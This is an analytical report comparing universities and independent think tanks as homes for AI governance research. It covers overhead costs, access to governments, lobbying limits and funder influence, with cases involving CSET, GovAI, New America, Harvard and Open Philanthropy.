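In the United States, the danger to hosts has come from the federal government. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced that it would pay no more than 15% for overhead. The Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation followed with their own caps.

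Courts blocked all four caps. In January 2026 an appeals court unanimously ruled that the NIH cap violated both a spending law and the agency's own regulations. The administration chose not to go to the Supreme Court and dropped its appeals in the other three cases, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science associations. Negotiated rates did not change in 2025.

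Congress's spending laws for 2026 also require the main science agencies to keep applying negotiated rates, as shown in *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a compilation by APLU, an association of public universities. A temporary funding law extends that protection until 11 December 2026, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). Senators have drafted spending bills for 2027 that would keep the rates negotiated for 2024, as Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports. No 15% cap was therefore in force in late November 2026, although the president's budget request for 2027 still included one.

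A newer proposal from the White House Office of Management and Budget could reduce what universities recover without changing their overhead rates. Under the draft rule, agencies would favour institutions with lower rates when applications were otherwise equal, Zhang reports. Universities would also need an agency's approval before charging for journal subscriptions or printing. The temporary funding law bars the office from finalising the rule until after 11 December, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, wants the next temporary law to extend that block, and Democrats also want to keep it, according to Quinn's *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule, Even if Not in Bills* (2026).

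The dispute matters to philanthropists because the NIH used their rates to defend its cap. The agency argued that 15% was comparable to what private foundations pay, and cited a study in which 67 of 72 universities were willing to accept grants with no overhead, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A university that accepts 10% from a foundation now has to consider that officials may cite that rate as a reason to pay it less.

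In a news report quoted in the forum thread *NIH slashes overhead payments for research*, universities reply that foundation grants are a small part of their funding. The report also quotes the argument that foundations are making further use of buildings and equipment the federal government has already paid for. This is a reasonable defence of taking some low-overhead money, but only while such grants remain a small share of funding and the federal payments continue.

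Those payments leave little to spare. A report for two university associations, summarised by Leonard, found that universities already subsidise the overhead on federal research. Public universities may also be unable to use other money to fill the gap. According to NEA (2025), a union for teachers and university staff, more states forbid using state funds or tuition fees to cover federal overhead than allow state funds to fill the gap.

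All this should make American universities more reluctant to accept 10%, particularly from a donor that wants to build a large centre. This is still a prediction, as there is no good count of the gifts they have refused since 2025. A university short of money may instead be more willing to take whatever a donor offers.

### What hosts supply without charge

A host university contributes staff time as well as overhead. If a professor who costs the university $250,000 a year spends a fifth of their time on a centre's research, the centre gets $50,000 of work that doesn't appear in any grant budget. A think tank would have to pay for the same hours.

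Universities in England and Northern Ireland make large contributions of this kind. In 2024–25 they spent £3.26 billion on research they funded themselves and recovered only a sixth of it. They spent another £3.15 billion on training and supervising research students and recovered less than half. A centre led by a salaried professor with several doctoral students benefits from both subsidies, while one that employs only contract researchers paid from its own grants gets much less.

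University researchers can also read journals for which a small think tank would have to buy individual subscriptions. Students provide research assistance, and the centre can recruit the best of them after seeing how they work.

Visas can matter more than any of these to a group that recruits internationally. A British employer needs a licence to sponsor most skilled foreign workers. Universities already have a licence and staff who handle visa applications, but a new think tank must apply for a licence. In the United States, universities are exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas, the main work visa for graduates. A think tank may also be exempt as a non-profit research organisation, but it has to show that it qualifies.

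Universities expect teaching and administrative work in return for hosting researchers. The University of Cambridge advertised for an assistant professor to join CSER in 2026, in a post initially funded for three years. Besides doing research, the appointee would teach, supervise and examine master's students, help with admissions and share in the department's administration. Teaching can bring a centre income, as it has at Cambridge, but a funder expecting a full-time policy researcher would be disappointed.

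### When a cheap grant burdens the host

If a centre's true overhead is 50% of its direct costs but it pays its host only 10% of those costs, the host's subsidy rises as the centre grows. The subsidy is $400,000 a year when direct costs are $1 million, and $2 million when they are $5 million. The director and the donor regard the larger grant as a success, but the head of the faculty has to find more rooms and administrative time without the money to pay for them.

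A faculty that loses money on every appointment at a centre may be slower to process appointments and less willing to defend the centre when budgets tighten. FHI complained of long administrative delays at Oxford, though there is no evidence that its overhead rate caused them.

However, the burden is easy to exaggerate. If 67 of 72 universities would accept a grant with no overhead, most of them must think such grants bring prestige, staff or ideas worth more than the extra cost. That cost may also be well below the average overhead rate. Five policy researchers in empty offices need little beyond some time from payroll and legal staff, though they cost much more if the university has to rent space or hire another administrator.

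A funder with a fixed limit can still narrow the gap by allowing some shared costs to be budgeted as direct costs. Coefficient Giving defines indirect costs as general expenses that an organisation has not allocated to a specific project, so a centre could ask to include its own finance officer and the rent for a separate office as direct costs. In the earlier example, moving $200,000 of the shared costs into the project budget would raise the grant to $1,320,000 and cut the host's share from $400,000 to $180,000. American universities may resist, because federal rules require them to treat similar costs the same way across projects.

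The university's research office can usually estimate the gap before anyone signs the grant. The funder can then decide whether to pay more of it, and ask which part of the university has agreed to pay the rest.

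## Who gets a hearing from governments?

Research reaches officials through hearings, consultations, private briefings, citations in official documents, secondments (temporary postings with another employer) and researchers who take government jobs. British MPs hear from more academics than think tank staff, while American officials who want science in a policy report get it mostly from think tanks, some of which belong to universities. In both countries, whether a group is based at a university or a think tank seems to matter less than its subject, its distance from the legislature and the people it knows.

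### Testimony

In *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*, Geddes (2018) counted 3,225 witnesses in the 2013–14 session before 24 select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that examine the government's work. Civil servants and public bodies supplied 36.8% of witnesses, universities and other higher education bodies 8.1% (260), and think tanks and research institutes 3.4% (109). Britain has far more academics than think tank researchers, so any one think tank researcher probably had a better chance of being invited than any one academic.

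In a sample from late 2013, Democratic Audit's *New analysis reveals what types of organisation give evidence* classed 39% of witnesses at House of Lords committees as independent experts, compared with 14% in the Commons. That category combines academics and think tank researchers, so a funder can use these figures to decide which chamber to approach, but not whether to fund a university centre or a think tank.

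*Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016* (Maher, Seguin and colleagues, 2020) is the best American count, but it covers only five disciplines. It records 15,506 appearances by economists, political scientists, psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists, of which 1,884 (12%) were on behalf of think tanks. The think tanks' share began to rise in the 1960s and climbed fastest in this century.

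The other 88% included academics, but many worked for government, companies or unions. The search method may also favour think tanks slightly. The researchers checked every witness from 205 think tanks by hand, but found most academics by searching for phrases such as "professor of economics", so they could have missed an economist listed only under a university's name.

For AI, there are lists of witnesses but no comparable count. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists the witnesses at a series of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. The academics included Gary Marcus of New York University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. The Senate seems to have wanted well-known professors, and it could have invited them even if no philanthropist had funded an AI governance centre.

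Helen Toner of CSET appears as an academic on the same list, although CSET calls itself a think tank. Toner had sat on OpenAI's board, and the hearing was about insiders' perspectives, so she would probably have been invited wherever she worked.

Staff of independent think tanks also testify on AI. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, testified before a Senate committee in March 2023. In September 2025 a House subcommittee heard from Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank more than a century old (*Turner Lee Oversight Testimony*, 2025).

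Being in a philosophy faculty didn't stop FHI from getting invitations to speak to officials. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) lists eight FHI researchers whom the UK Parliament invited to present. Nick Bostrom, the institute's founder, spoke at the United Nations in 2015, and Allan Dafoe addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Sandberg was writing the history of his own institute, so he lists its successes but not how often officials ignored it.

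Overall, universities have the advantage at British hearings, at least in numbers. In Congress neither home has a clear lead on AI.

### Consultations and briefings

Anyone can answer a public consultation, so the advantage goes to whoever can write a good response before it closes. That is usually a think tank, because its staff have no lectures to give and can set aside other work for two weeks. A university centre with full-time policy researchers can do the same.

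Politicians may not read a written submission. Several MPs told Geddes they did not have time to read the hundreds of submissions an inquiry might receive, and parliamentary staff often analysed them instead. The staff also help to write the report, so a submission can still matter, but a researcher has a better chance of changing an MP's mind in person.

Officials also ask chosen organisations for comments on drafts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review that Bengio chairs, lists GovAI, RAND and the Institute for Law and AI among its civil society reviewers. In an earlier edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the British government's secretariat thanked GovAI and four other UK organisations for their help. None of the five was a university centre, but universities still had a role, since a professor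 was in charge of the whole report.

Nobody counts private briefings, but think tanks probably have the advantage in them because many have offices in the capital and staff whose job is to know officials. For example, Carrier Management (2026) reported in April on a discussion of AI at which experts took questions from members of Congress. The experts included Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network.

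RAND has an even more direct route to government, because the US government is its main funder. An official who has commissioned a study has a reason to read it and can ask for a briefing before it is finished. The drawback is that the official also helps to choose the question.

University researchers have briefed governments. Toby Ord of FHI advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), and FHI staff set up a project during the pandemic that gave forecasts to officials from several governments, Sandberg reports. In 2021 FHI helped to write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank. Haydn Belfield of CSER also co-wrote it, so Cambridge's advice reached ministers by the same route. The universities supplied much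 of the expertise, and the think tank presented it in a form and under a name that suited British officials.

### Citations in official documents

Government documents seldom cite academic work directly. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million documents in Overton, a database of policy publications from around the world. Only 4.7% of government documents cited any scholarly work, compared with 31.0% of think tank documents. Part of the gap must arise because governments publish many short notices that don't need references. Still, an official is more likely to find a journal article cited in a think tank's document than in another department's.

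*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) examines what 105 federal, state and city bodies cited between 1998 and 2021. When these bodies cited a policy document with scientific references, it came most often from a think tank. In Congress, think tanks produced close to 58% of such documents cited. When the bodies cited a policy document without scientific references, it usually came from another part of government.

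This result is weaker evidence for independent think tanks than it first appears. The study compared think tanks only with governments and intergovernmental organisations, and had no category for universities. It also counted Harvard's Belfer Center, Stanford's Hoover Institution and Rice University's Baker Institute as think tanks, so a university centre that publishes policy reports would add to the think tanks' score. The result is a good reason to write policy reports as well as journal articles, but it is very little evidence about whether universities or independent think tanks should employ the writers.

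Party also affects who gets cited. Kim and colleagues estimate that the odds of a House committee document citing a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher when Democrats controlled the House, and the odds of it citing a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. Control of the House made no statistically significant difference to citations of non-ideological think tanks such as RAND. A group that wants to be useful after the next election has good reason to avoid a party label, whether it is a university centre or an independent think tank.

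Academic papers have this problem too. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) studied 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science when Democrats were in control, and only 5–6% of the cited papers were used by both sides. In one pair of reports on the minimum wage, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank cited 62 papers between them but had only one in common. University researchers may have their work cited in Congress without any say in what it is used to support.

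There seems to be no published count of whose AI research governments cite, and Kim and colleagues' data stop more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. CSET says the White House, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service have all cited its work. That is an impressive list for a centre then less than three years old, but no one could rank CSET against other groups unless they published similar lists.

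### Secondments and government jobs

Universities are better placed than think tanks to lend staff to governments. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow university staff, usually for up to two years, and share the cost of their salaries. Agencies can borrow from other non-profits only after certifying that those organisations qualify. A large university can also spare a researcher more easily than a think tank that has only eight.

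According to Sandberg, FHI seconded several junior researchers to advise the British government on technology policy. CSET staff have served as fellows in Congress and the executive branch.

Public money for this sort of exchange also tends to favour universities. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, is paying for the Evidence Exchange, a programme that will bring together universities and research organisations to give public and civil servants easier access to research and training. CSER takes part, and the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertises a post there to develop workshops and training, funded until July 2029. Applicants with experience of local and regional government, which AI governance groups often neglect, are particularly welcome. The programme is too new to have results, but it gives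 CSER several years of regular contact with officials without needing money from AI philanthropists.

Researchers probably influence government most by moving into it permanently, since they then help to make the decisions. Think tanks and hybrids have an advantage here because they recruit people who want such jobs. Within three years of CSET's founding, its former staff, including Matheny, its first director, had jobs at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. A professor who leaves for government may lose years of publications, though many universities will hold the post open for a while.

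GovAI's website does not list the alumni who have gone into government. One well-known case is Jade Leung, who was on the original AI governance team at Oxford, later worked at OpenAI, and then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute. It is hard to say how much of the credit for her move into government belongs to a university centre, a think tank or a company.

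A funder can easily overrate moves from think tanks into government. Officials must follow their ministers' priorities, and someone who has left a think tank no longer owes it anything. Some critics worry instead that funders gain influence through people they once supported.

### How much may a charity lobby?

Most American think tanks and private universities are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which limits lobbying. Lobbying here means trying to influence particular legislation. It does not include advice to an agency on a regulation, a balanced analysis of a bill, or testimony that a committee has requested in writing. Most of an AI governance researcher's work is therefore unrestricted, but urging a senator to vote for a licensing bill counts as lobbying.

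By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities, but the law doesn't define how much is substantial. A charity can instead choose the expenditure test, a clearer rule that sets a limit in dollars. For a think tank that spends $2 million a year on its charitable work, the limit is calculated as follows.

| Part of annual spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
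|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| **Total: $2,000,000** | | **$250,000** |

A group may spend at most a quarter of the total, $62,500, on asking the public to contact legislators. The rest could pay for one or two lobbyists, which is more than many research groups would want.

The 5% rate continues above $2 million until the limit reaches $1 million, at annual spending of $17 million, and the limit then stops rising. A university that spends $2 billion a year therefore has the same $1 million limit as a think tank that spends $17 million.

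A centre inside that university has no limit of its own, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose the test for itself. If the centre spends $2 million, that is a thousandth of the university's budget, and the same share of the limit would be $1,000. It would also compete with the university's own lobbyists, who want research funding and student aid. Many large universities find $1 million too little and stay with the default rule, but that rule also applies to the whole institution. Either way, the university has a reason to control what its centres say about bills. State universities may face further rules under state law.

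The limit on lobbying matters most to funders who want legislation passed. They would do better to support an independent think tank or a 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(4), as the Center for AI Policy was, can lobby without a cap. Private foundations must avoid earmarking grants for lobbying, because they would owe tax on those grants, but they can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying.

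In Britain, the choice between a university and a charitable think tank makes much less difference. Both may campaign for a change in the law if it furthers their charitable purposes, and no formula limits their spending on it. Neither may support a political party or exist mainly to pursue a political aim.

### Is it the home that opens the door?

London supplied 38% of all academic witnesses on Geddes's list, and 47% of all witnesses from outside government and the public sector. University College London supplied 26, the London School of Economics 19 and King's College London 17. Cambridge supplied only 10, so prestige alone does not explain which academics MPs heard. Distance did not exclude Oxford, which is an hour from London by train and came second with 24.

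Geddes attributes this partly to how committees work. They often arrange hearings at short notice, when witnesses who live nearby are more likely to be free. They also prefer people who are already known in policy circles and will perform well in front of MPs. A think tank in Westminster meets all these conditions, but a university centre with an office there can too. CSET is in Washington because Georgetown is, and that location may have helped it as much as its legal form.

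Subject makes an even larger difference. Think tanks supplied 6% of witnesses to House committees between 2011 and 2018, but nearly 24% at the Foreign Affairs Committee and nearly 29% at the Budget Committee, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Foreign influence?*. Their legal form was the same at every committee, but they testified more often where members wanted what they produced. A group that studies AI and national security can therefore probably expect more invitations than one that studies AI and farming, whether it is a university centre or a think tank.

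Personal contacts are harder to measure, but they played a part in most of the AI cases. CSET's founders came largely from government, as did Beall, and Toner had been on OpenAI's board. These people would have taken their contacts with them to another employer.

GovAI's move out of Oxford in 2021 is the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because the team stayed much the same. A fair test would count GovAI's invitations, briefings and citations for three years before and after the move, and compare them with those of groups that stayed in universities, such as CSER, over the same years. The comparison is needed because ChatGPT was released in 2022, and governments then began to consult almost everyone who knew about AI. Nobody appears to have done such a test.

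On present evidence, a funder who wants access to governments should look first at a group's subject, its location and the careers of its senior staff. Whether the group is a university centre or an independent think tank matters in a few specific ways, the clearest being the American limit on lobbying.

### Being heard and changing a decision

None of these counts measures influence. Maher and colleagues say that their data cannot show how Congress used social scientists' testimony. A committee may call an expert to learn something, or to get support for what its members have already decided.

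*How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*, a study of citations in policy documents, describes three ways governments use research. Instrumental use affects a particular decision. Conceptual use changes how officials think over a longer period. In symbolic use, a politician picks out a finding to win an argument. When a British prime minister quoted Ord's book to the UN General Assembly, the book got excellent publicity, but the quotation could have been any of these three kinds of use.

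A witness who convinces a parliamentary committee may still not change government policy. Geddes cites research by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell on seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted 40% of the committees' recommendations, including 55% of those calling for small changes but only 14% of those calling for large ones. It may have been planning to make some of the accepted changes anyway.

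Saif Khan's research at CSET on chip-making equipment is more likely to have influenced policy. Khan later joined the staff of the National Security Council, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of such equipment to China. This link between the research, the researcher and the policy is stronger evidence of influence than a citation. But other officials and analysts also wanted controls, and it is impossible to know what would have happened without Khan.

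A funder can improve on this evidence at little cost. Before a grant starts, the group could write down which decision it hopes to affect, who will make it and what it expects that person to do without its input. After the decision, an outsider could interview the officials involved and compare their drafts from before and after they met the researchers. This would work equally well for a university centre and a think tank, and the funder would learn far more from it than from another list of hearings.

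## Which home is freer of its funders?

Neither home is clearly freer of its funders on the evidence so far. A university can protect its researchers from an unhappy donor, but it may not want to upset donors of its own. An independent think tank has fewer interests to balance, but its board can hardly defy a funder that supplies most of its income. The number of funders a group has and the length of its researchers' contracts probably matter more than which kind of home it has.

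### How funders influence research

Funders choose which questions get answered by paying for one project and turning down another. This is not improper, but it can skew a whole field. If every large funder cares most about catastrophic risks, few people will study how welfare offices use AI.

A funder can also influence who gets hired. Open Philanthropy, for example, had some say over CSET's leadership because it had warned that it would reconsider its support if Jason Matheny left. Some contracts give a funder the right to approve publication, which lets it edit or block results. Researchers who hope for another grant may withhold criticism, even if the funder would not have minded it.

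| Form of influence | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Proposals the funder rejected; topics that only groups with other funders study |
| Influencing hires | Grant terms that name people; job advertisements that ask for the funder's views; emails about candidates |
| Editing or blocking results | Contracts with a right of approval; earlier drafts; finished reports that never came out |
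| Self-censorship | Confidential interviews with staff; fewer criticisms of a donor after a gift than before it |

Self-censorship is the hardest of the four to detect because it need not leave a written record. Agreement between a funder and its grantees is weak evidence of any of the four, since funders look for people who already agree with them. A better test would compare what a group published before and after its first grant. Nobody seems to have done this for AI governance groups.

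### Which protections work?

Tenure is the strongest protection a university offers. An American professor with tenure has a permanent post that the university can end only for serious cause, so angering a donor does not threaten the professor's salary. Britain abolished tenure for new appointments in the late 1980s, though the law still protects academics from losing their jobs for holding unpopular opinions.

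Most researchers at these centres have fixed-term contracts, so tenure seldom protects them. For instance, Cambridge advertised an assistant professorship at CSER that initially had funding for only three years. A university can get rid of a contract researcher by letting the contract run out, and the researcher would find it very hard to prove that a donor was the reason.

Oxford and Cambridge both have committees that review large or sensitive gifts. These committees can turn away a disreputable donor or refuse a contract that restricts publication. They can do much less once the money has arrived, when a dean may start thinking about the donor's next gift.

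A think tank's board can also refuse a grant, and it has a legal duty to put the organisation's interests first. How much protection the board gives depends on who its members are and whether the organisation could survive without the money.

Both homes have rules on conflicts of interest. The University of Oxford's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers staff, students, visiting researchers and outside members of its committees. CSET follows Georgetown's policy and also keeps an internal register of employees' outside interests, which it reviews twice a year and whenever a project starts. Someone with a conflict may have to disclose it in the report or leave the project. These rules are good at identifying an analyst who owns shares in a chipmaker, but they do little about an employer's dependence on a donor, because an analyst with no outside interests has nothing to register.

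Disclosing funders lets readers judge possible bias, but does not remove it. Having several funders does more to reduce bias, because a group can then survive losing one of them.

### Who pays for CSET?

CSET publishes its donors' names and the size of their gifts, which is more than many think tanks do. The list in its *Funding Policy* has 30 entries.

| Total given | Number of entries | Donors include |
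|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 1 | Open Philanthropy |
| $1 million to $9,999,999 | 6 | Google.org, Musk Foundation, Hewlett Foundation |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 1 | Diller – von Furstenberg Foundation |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 6 | Frontier Model Forum AI Safety Fund, Rockefeller Foundation |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | 10 | Apple, Microsoft, Google Research, Scale AI, Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
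| $2,500 to $14,999 | 6 | Nvidia |

The list gives bands rather than exact amounts, so Open Philanthropy's share of CSET's funding can only be estimated as a range. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). If all the other donors gave the most their bands allow, about $66 million in total, Open Philanthropy's share would be 59%. If they gave the least, about $8 million, its share would be 92%. Any later grants from Open Philanthropy would raise both percentages.

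By the same method, the gifts from Google, Apple, Microsoft, Scale AI, Nvidia and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, total between $1.3 million and $11.3 million. CSET could replace most of the companies' money far more easily than Open Philanthropy's, though readers may find the companies more worrying as funders.

CSET says its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff's ideas. This may well be true, but readers can't confirm it from CSET's donor list. The list doesn't give the dates or purposes of donations, so readers can't tell whether Google's charity paid for a particular report on cloud computing.

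### GovAI and DeepMind

In 2021 GovAI announced that it was becoming independent of Oxford, and that its founder, Allan Dafoe, would co-lead it while holding a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The university had said that he could not hold both that role and an Oxford post. GovAI did not give the university's reason, which may have had nothing to do with conflicts of interest.

A commenter on the announcement objected to the new arrangement, arguing that a co-leader employed by DeepMind would have a severe conflict of interest over anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind, and AI regulation can affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda also included questions about how states might take control of AI companies.

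GovAI replied that it would keep studying regulation, and that it had so far seldom judged whether there should be more or less of it. It planned a board with no majority from industry, policy or academia. People with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, for example if GovAI ranked AI companies by how responsible they were.

Withdrawal would work well for such a ranking, but it does not fully answer the objection. If researchers never propose a study because they expect a leader to dislike it, the leader has no decision to withdraw from.

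When GovAI relaunched, Ben Garfinkel led it and Dafoe became its president, a role in which GovAI said he would advise and collaborate on research. Dafoe also sat on the advisory board, as did Ajeya Cotra, who worked at GovAI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy. In its written policy, GovAI asked people to withdraw from decisions where they had a moderate or strong conflict of interest. Those with a strong conflict also had to withhold their opinions. By 2024 GovAI had a board of directors that included neither Dafoe nor Cotra.

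GovAI also said it did not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations. The commenter wanted a permanent ban, because the possibility of a future gift can make people cautious. The commenter later withdrew a claim that Alphabet must maximise its share price, but stood by the rest of the argument.

The debate concerned DeepMind, which gave GovAI no money. Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given just over $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds just over $170,000, so Open Philanthropy supplied about four-fifths of the money from these three sources. A researcher at GovAI had more to lose by offending Open Philanthropy than by offending DeepMind.

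### New America and Google

The best-known dispute at a think tank involved New America, a Washington organisation with more than 200 employees. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's executive chairman, had given it $21 million over the years. Barry Lynn ran its Open Markets programme, which studied monopolies and often criticised Google.

In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Open Markets published a short statement praising the fine. New America took the statement off its website and put it back a few hours later, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, which summarises the New York Times's report. Within days, Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, told Lynn that the whole team had to leave. She dismissed him on 30 August.

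Lynn blamed Google. Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) reports that Sarah Miller, a member of the team, said Slaughter had told Lynn about a message from Schmidt. In *New America's Response to the New York Times* (2017), Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the team's removal "absolutely false". She wrote that Open Markets had held the same views for more than ten years, so they were not news to Google. She said that she had dismissed Lynn because he repeatedly refused to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality, and that she had spent two months trying to turn the programme into a separate organisation. Farrell reports in *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee* that Schmidt also denied that his displeasure had anything to do with the decision.

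New America released some of Slaughter's emails, and The Intercept (2017) obtained Lynn's replies. A year before the fine, Open Markets had organised a conference on monopolies with Senator Elizabeth Warren as its main speaker. Slaughter, who was about to meet Google's chief lobbyist, complained that Lynn had not warned colleagues or Google about the conference. She was trying to expand New America's relationship with Google, and told Lynn to think about "how you are imperilling funding for others".

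The emails show that New America's chief executive considered a donor's reaction when she judged a programme's work, though they do not prove that Google asked for Lynn's removal. They also show that Lynn censored himself. Warren had originally planned to give her speech at New America's annual conference, but Lynn discouraged this because it might make senior people uncomfortable.

### Harvard and Meta's founder

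Joan Donovan led a research project on media manipulation at Harvard's Kennedy School. In October 2021 she began planning a public archive of internal Facebook documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. That December the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, committed $500 million to Harvard for a centre on artificial intelligence.

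In Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University’s Kennedy School* (2023), Donovan's lawyers say that in August 2022 the school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, stopped her from hiring and raising money, and told her that she did not have academic freedom. In January 2023 the school barred her from holding public events. It ended her job that August, although her contract ran until December 2024. She argues that the school did all this to protect its relationships with donors connected to Meta.

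The Harvard Kennedy School's *Statement by HKS on recent news concerning allegations against the Kennedy School* calls the allegations of donor interference false. The school says its research projects must be led by a faculty member, and that Donovan was on the staff but not the faculty. After the project's original faculty leader left Harvard, the school looked for a replacement, failed to find one and gave the project more than a year to close. Donovan told the Associated Press that she had not known of any search.

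The school also said that it had received none of the $500 million, which went to the university for an unrelated project (Bajak, 2023, *Disinformation scholar accuses Harvard of muzzling her work related to Facebook*). Harvard did publish an archive of the Facebook documents. Meta asked for more than 800 redactions to the archive's roughly 20,000 images, and the school made about 160, nearly all to protect the names of junior employees or outsiders. A university eager to please Meta would probably have agreed to more, though Donovan says the archive was less ambitious than the one she had planned.

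The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied any involvement. According to *Ex-Harvard 'misinformation and disinformation' expert accused of lying about Meta's role*, an article on the conservative news site Campus Reform, the Chronicle of Higher Education investigated in 2024 and reported that Donovan had given no evidence for her claim that Meta influenced the decision. Donovan told the Columbia Journalism Review that it made no difference whether Meta had pressed the dean or the dean had guessed that rich donors would be upset, because her project closed either way.

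The timing fits Donovan's account but does not prove it. The freeze came more than eight months after the gift, and the loss of the faculty leader could also have caused it. The case is stronger evidence that raising money does not secure a researcher's job. Even by the school's own account, Donovan could not continue without a faculty sponsor, although she says she had raised $12 million. Her lawyers say she had to leave millions of dollars behind at Harvard.

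Although Lynn and Donovan worked in different kinds of home, each led a small team inside a large institution whose leaders had other donors to consider. Having many funders protects an institution as a whole, but it gives each team more donors it might offend. This problem affects programmes in large think tanks as much as university centres, but not small independent think tanks, because they have no parent institution.

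### Did Open Philanthropy steer American policy?

Since 2023, journalists and politicians have accused Open Philanthropy of shaping American AI policy through the people and groups it paid. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, described grants to RAND, CSET and other think tanks. It also described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology experts in government and had fellows in the offices of several senators working on AI. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

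Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that a licensing system for advanced AI, which some Open Philanthropy grantees favoured, would entrench a few leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Another critic, Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's links to those companies. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on its board.

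All those accused replied. Moskovitz said he would put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the organisation funded many people who did not share its concerns, and that rules for the most advanced models would cost the largest companies the most. RAND and CSET said funders had no control over their findings. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or test applicants' beliefs about long-term AI risks.

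Bordelon found an August 2022 document that seems to conflict with this last reply. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. This is some evidence of influence over hires, but not of a test that every fellow had to pass.

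RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed licensing plan in April 2023, the same month Open Philanthropy awarded RAND a $5.5 million grant. RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations. A plan that detailed could hardly have resulted from a grant made the same month, so Open Philanthropy more likely chose people who already held these views than changed their minds.

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked four federal agencies for details of staff they had borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* quotes Cruz's charge that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". His letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) supports the charge mainly with press reports, including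 Bordelon's. Its better point is that agencies do not have to report these placements to the government's personnel office, so outsiders cannot easily count them.

The Washington Examiner later obtained documents about one placement. Matheny, by then at the White House, borrowed Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, and Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the money came from taxpayers, not Moskovitz. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper accepted that ties to CSET did not mean CSET's donors dictated anyone's views.

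A second article, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and that some fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. This counts against the idea that Horizon sends people to Congress with a single message.

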